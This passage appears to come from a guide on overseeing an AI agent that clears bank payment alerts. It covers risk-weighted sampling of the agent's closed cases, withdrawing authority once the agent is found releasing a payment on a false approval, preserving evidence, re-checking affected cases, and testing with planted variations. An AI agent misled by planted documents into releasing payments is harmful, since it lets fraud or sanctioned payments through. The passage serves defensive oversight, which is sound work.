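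Risk-weighted sampling takes more cases from groups where manipulation is more likely. For a bank, these could include cleared near matches, new customers paying new payees, and cases in which all the evidence came from the customer. Suppose one in 1,000 closed cases is manipulated, and these higher-risk groups make up 10% of closed cases but 70% of the manipulated ones. Seven in 1,000 higher-risk cases are then manipulated. If the bank samples 400 higher-risk cases and 100 others, a perfect reviewer has a 94% chance of finding at least one manipulated case, compared with 39% for 500 cases chosen at random.

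The 100 ordinary cases help protect the bank if it has misjudged where the risk is. Even if every manipulated case were outside the high-risk group, reviewing these 100 would give the bank roughly a one-in-ten chance of finding one. The bank should choose them at random and keep its selection rules secret, because an insider who knew that nobody re-checks payments below 5,000 euros could stay under that amount. To estimate the overall rate of manipulation from a weighted sample, the bank also has to weight each group's results by the group's share of all closures, or it will overestimate the problem.

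### After the bank finds a manipulated case

If a re-check reveals that the importer's payment went out because the agent accepted a false approval, the bank should act before it knows how often this has happened. It should first withdraw the agent's authority to close alerts or recommend releases. The agent could still collect documents for analysts if the bank is sure that the collection is sound. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, similarly calls for monitoring systems that halt an agent or alert a person when they detect a failure. Other agents with the same model or instructions may have the same weakness, so the bank should restrict them too.

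Cases will then pile up, and the bank has to hold those payments however long the queue gets. Releasing them automatically, as Payoneer's system did, would let many bad payments through instead of one.

The bank also needs to preserve the evidence before anyone repairs the agent. It should stop automatic deletion and save the conversation, tool logs, check receipts, original documents, and the versions of the model, instructions and exemption lists in use at the time. The original files matter because extracted text may lack the passage or formatting that misled the agent. Someone outside the team that runs the agent should hold the copies, in case an insider was involved.

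The bank can start looking for other affected cases by searching for those with the same customer, payee, account manager or wording as the known case, and for every release that cites an approval with no matching record. It should reopen these cases from source records, without using the suspect agent, starting with payments it can still stop or recall.

For the remaining cases, a sample can help the bank decide how many to re-check, but it may not justify stopping. If the agent closed 20,000 alerts while it had the flaw, and a proper re-check of 300 finds nothing, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% were manipulated, which could still be 200 cases. If the flaw could have let through payments to sanctioned people, the bank should probably re-check every case the flaw could have affected.

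Time limits for reporting may start before this work is finished, so the bank shouldn't wait for engineers to explain the agent's failure before it reports suspicious activity or discloses a payment to a sanctioned person. Staff who contact the importer for more information must also avoid tipping it off.

Before the bank returns any authority to the repaired agent, the agent should correctly handle the original case and planted variations that its developers haven't seen. If it passes only the original, the bank may have taught it to recognise one false approval while leaving it vulnerable to others. Once it passes all of these tests, the bank should return its authority gradually, starting with recommendations that a person checks.
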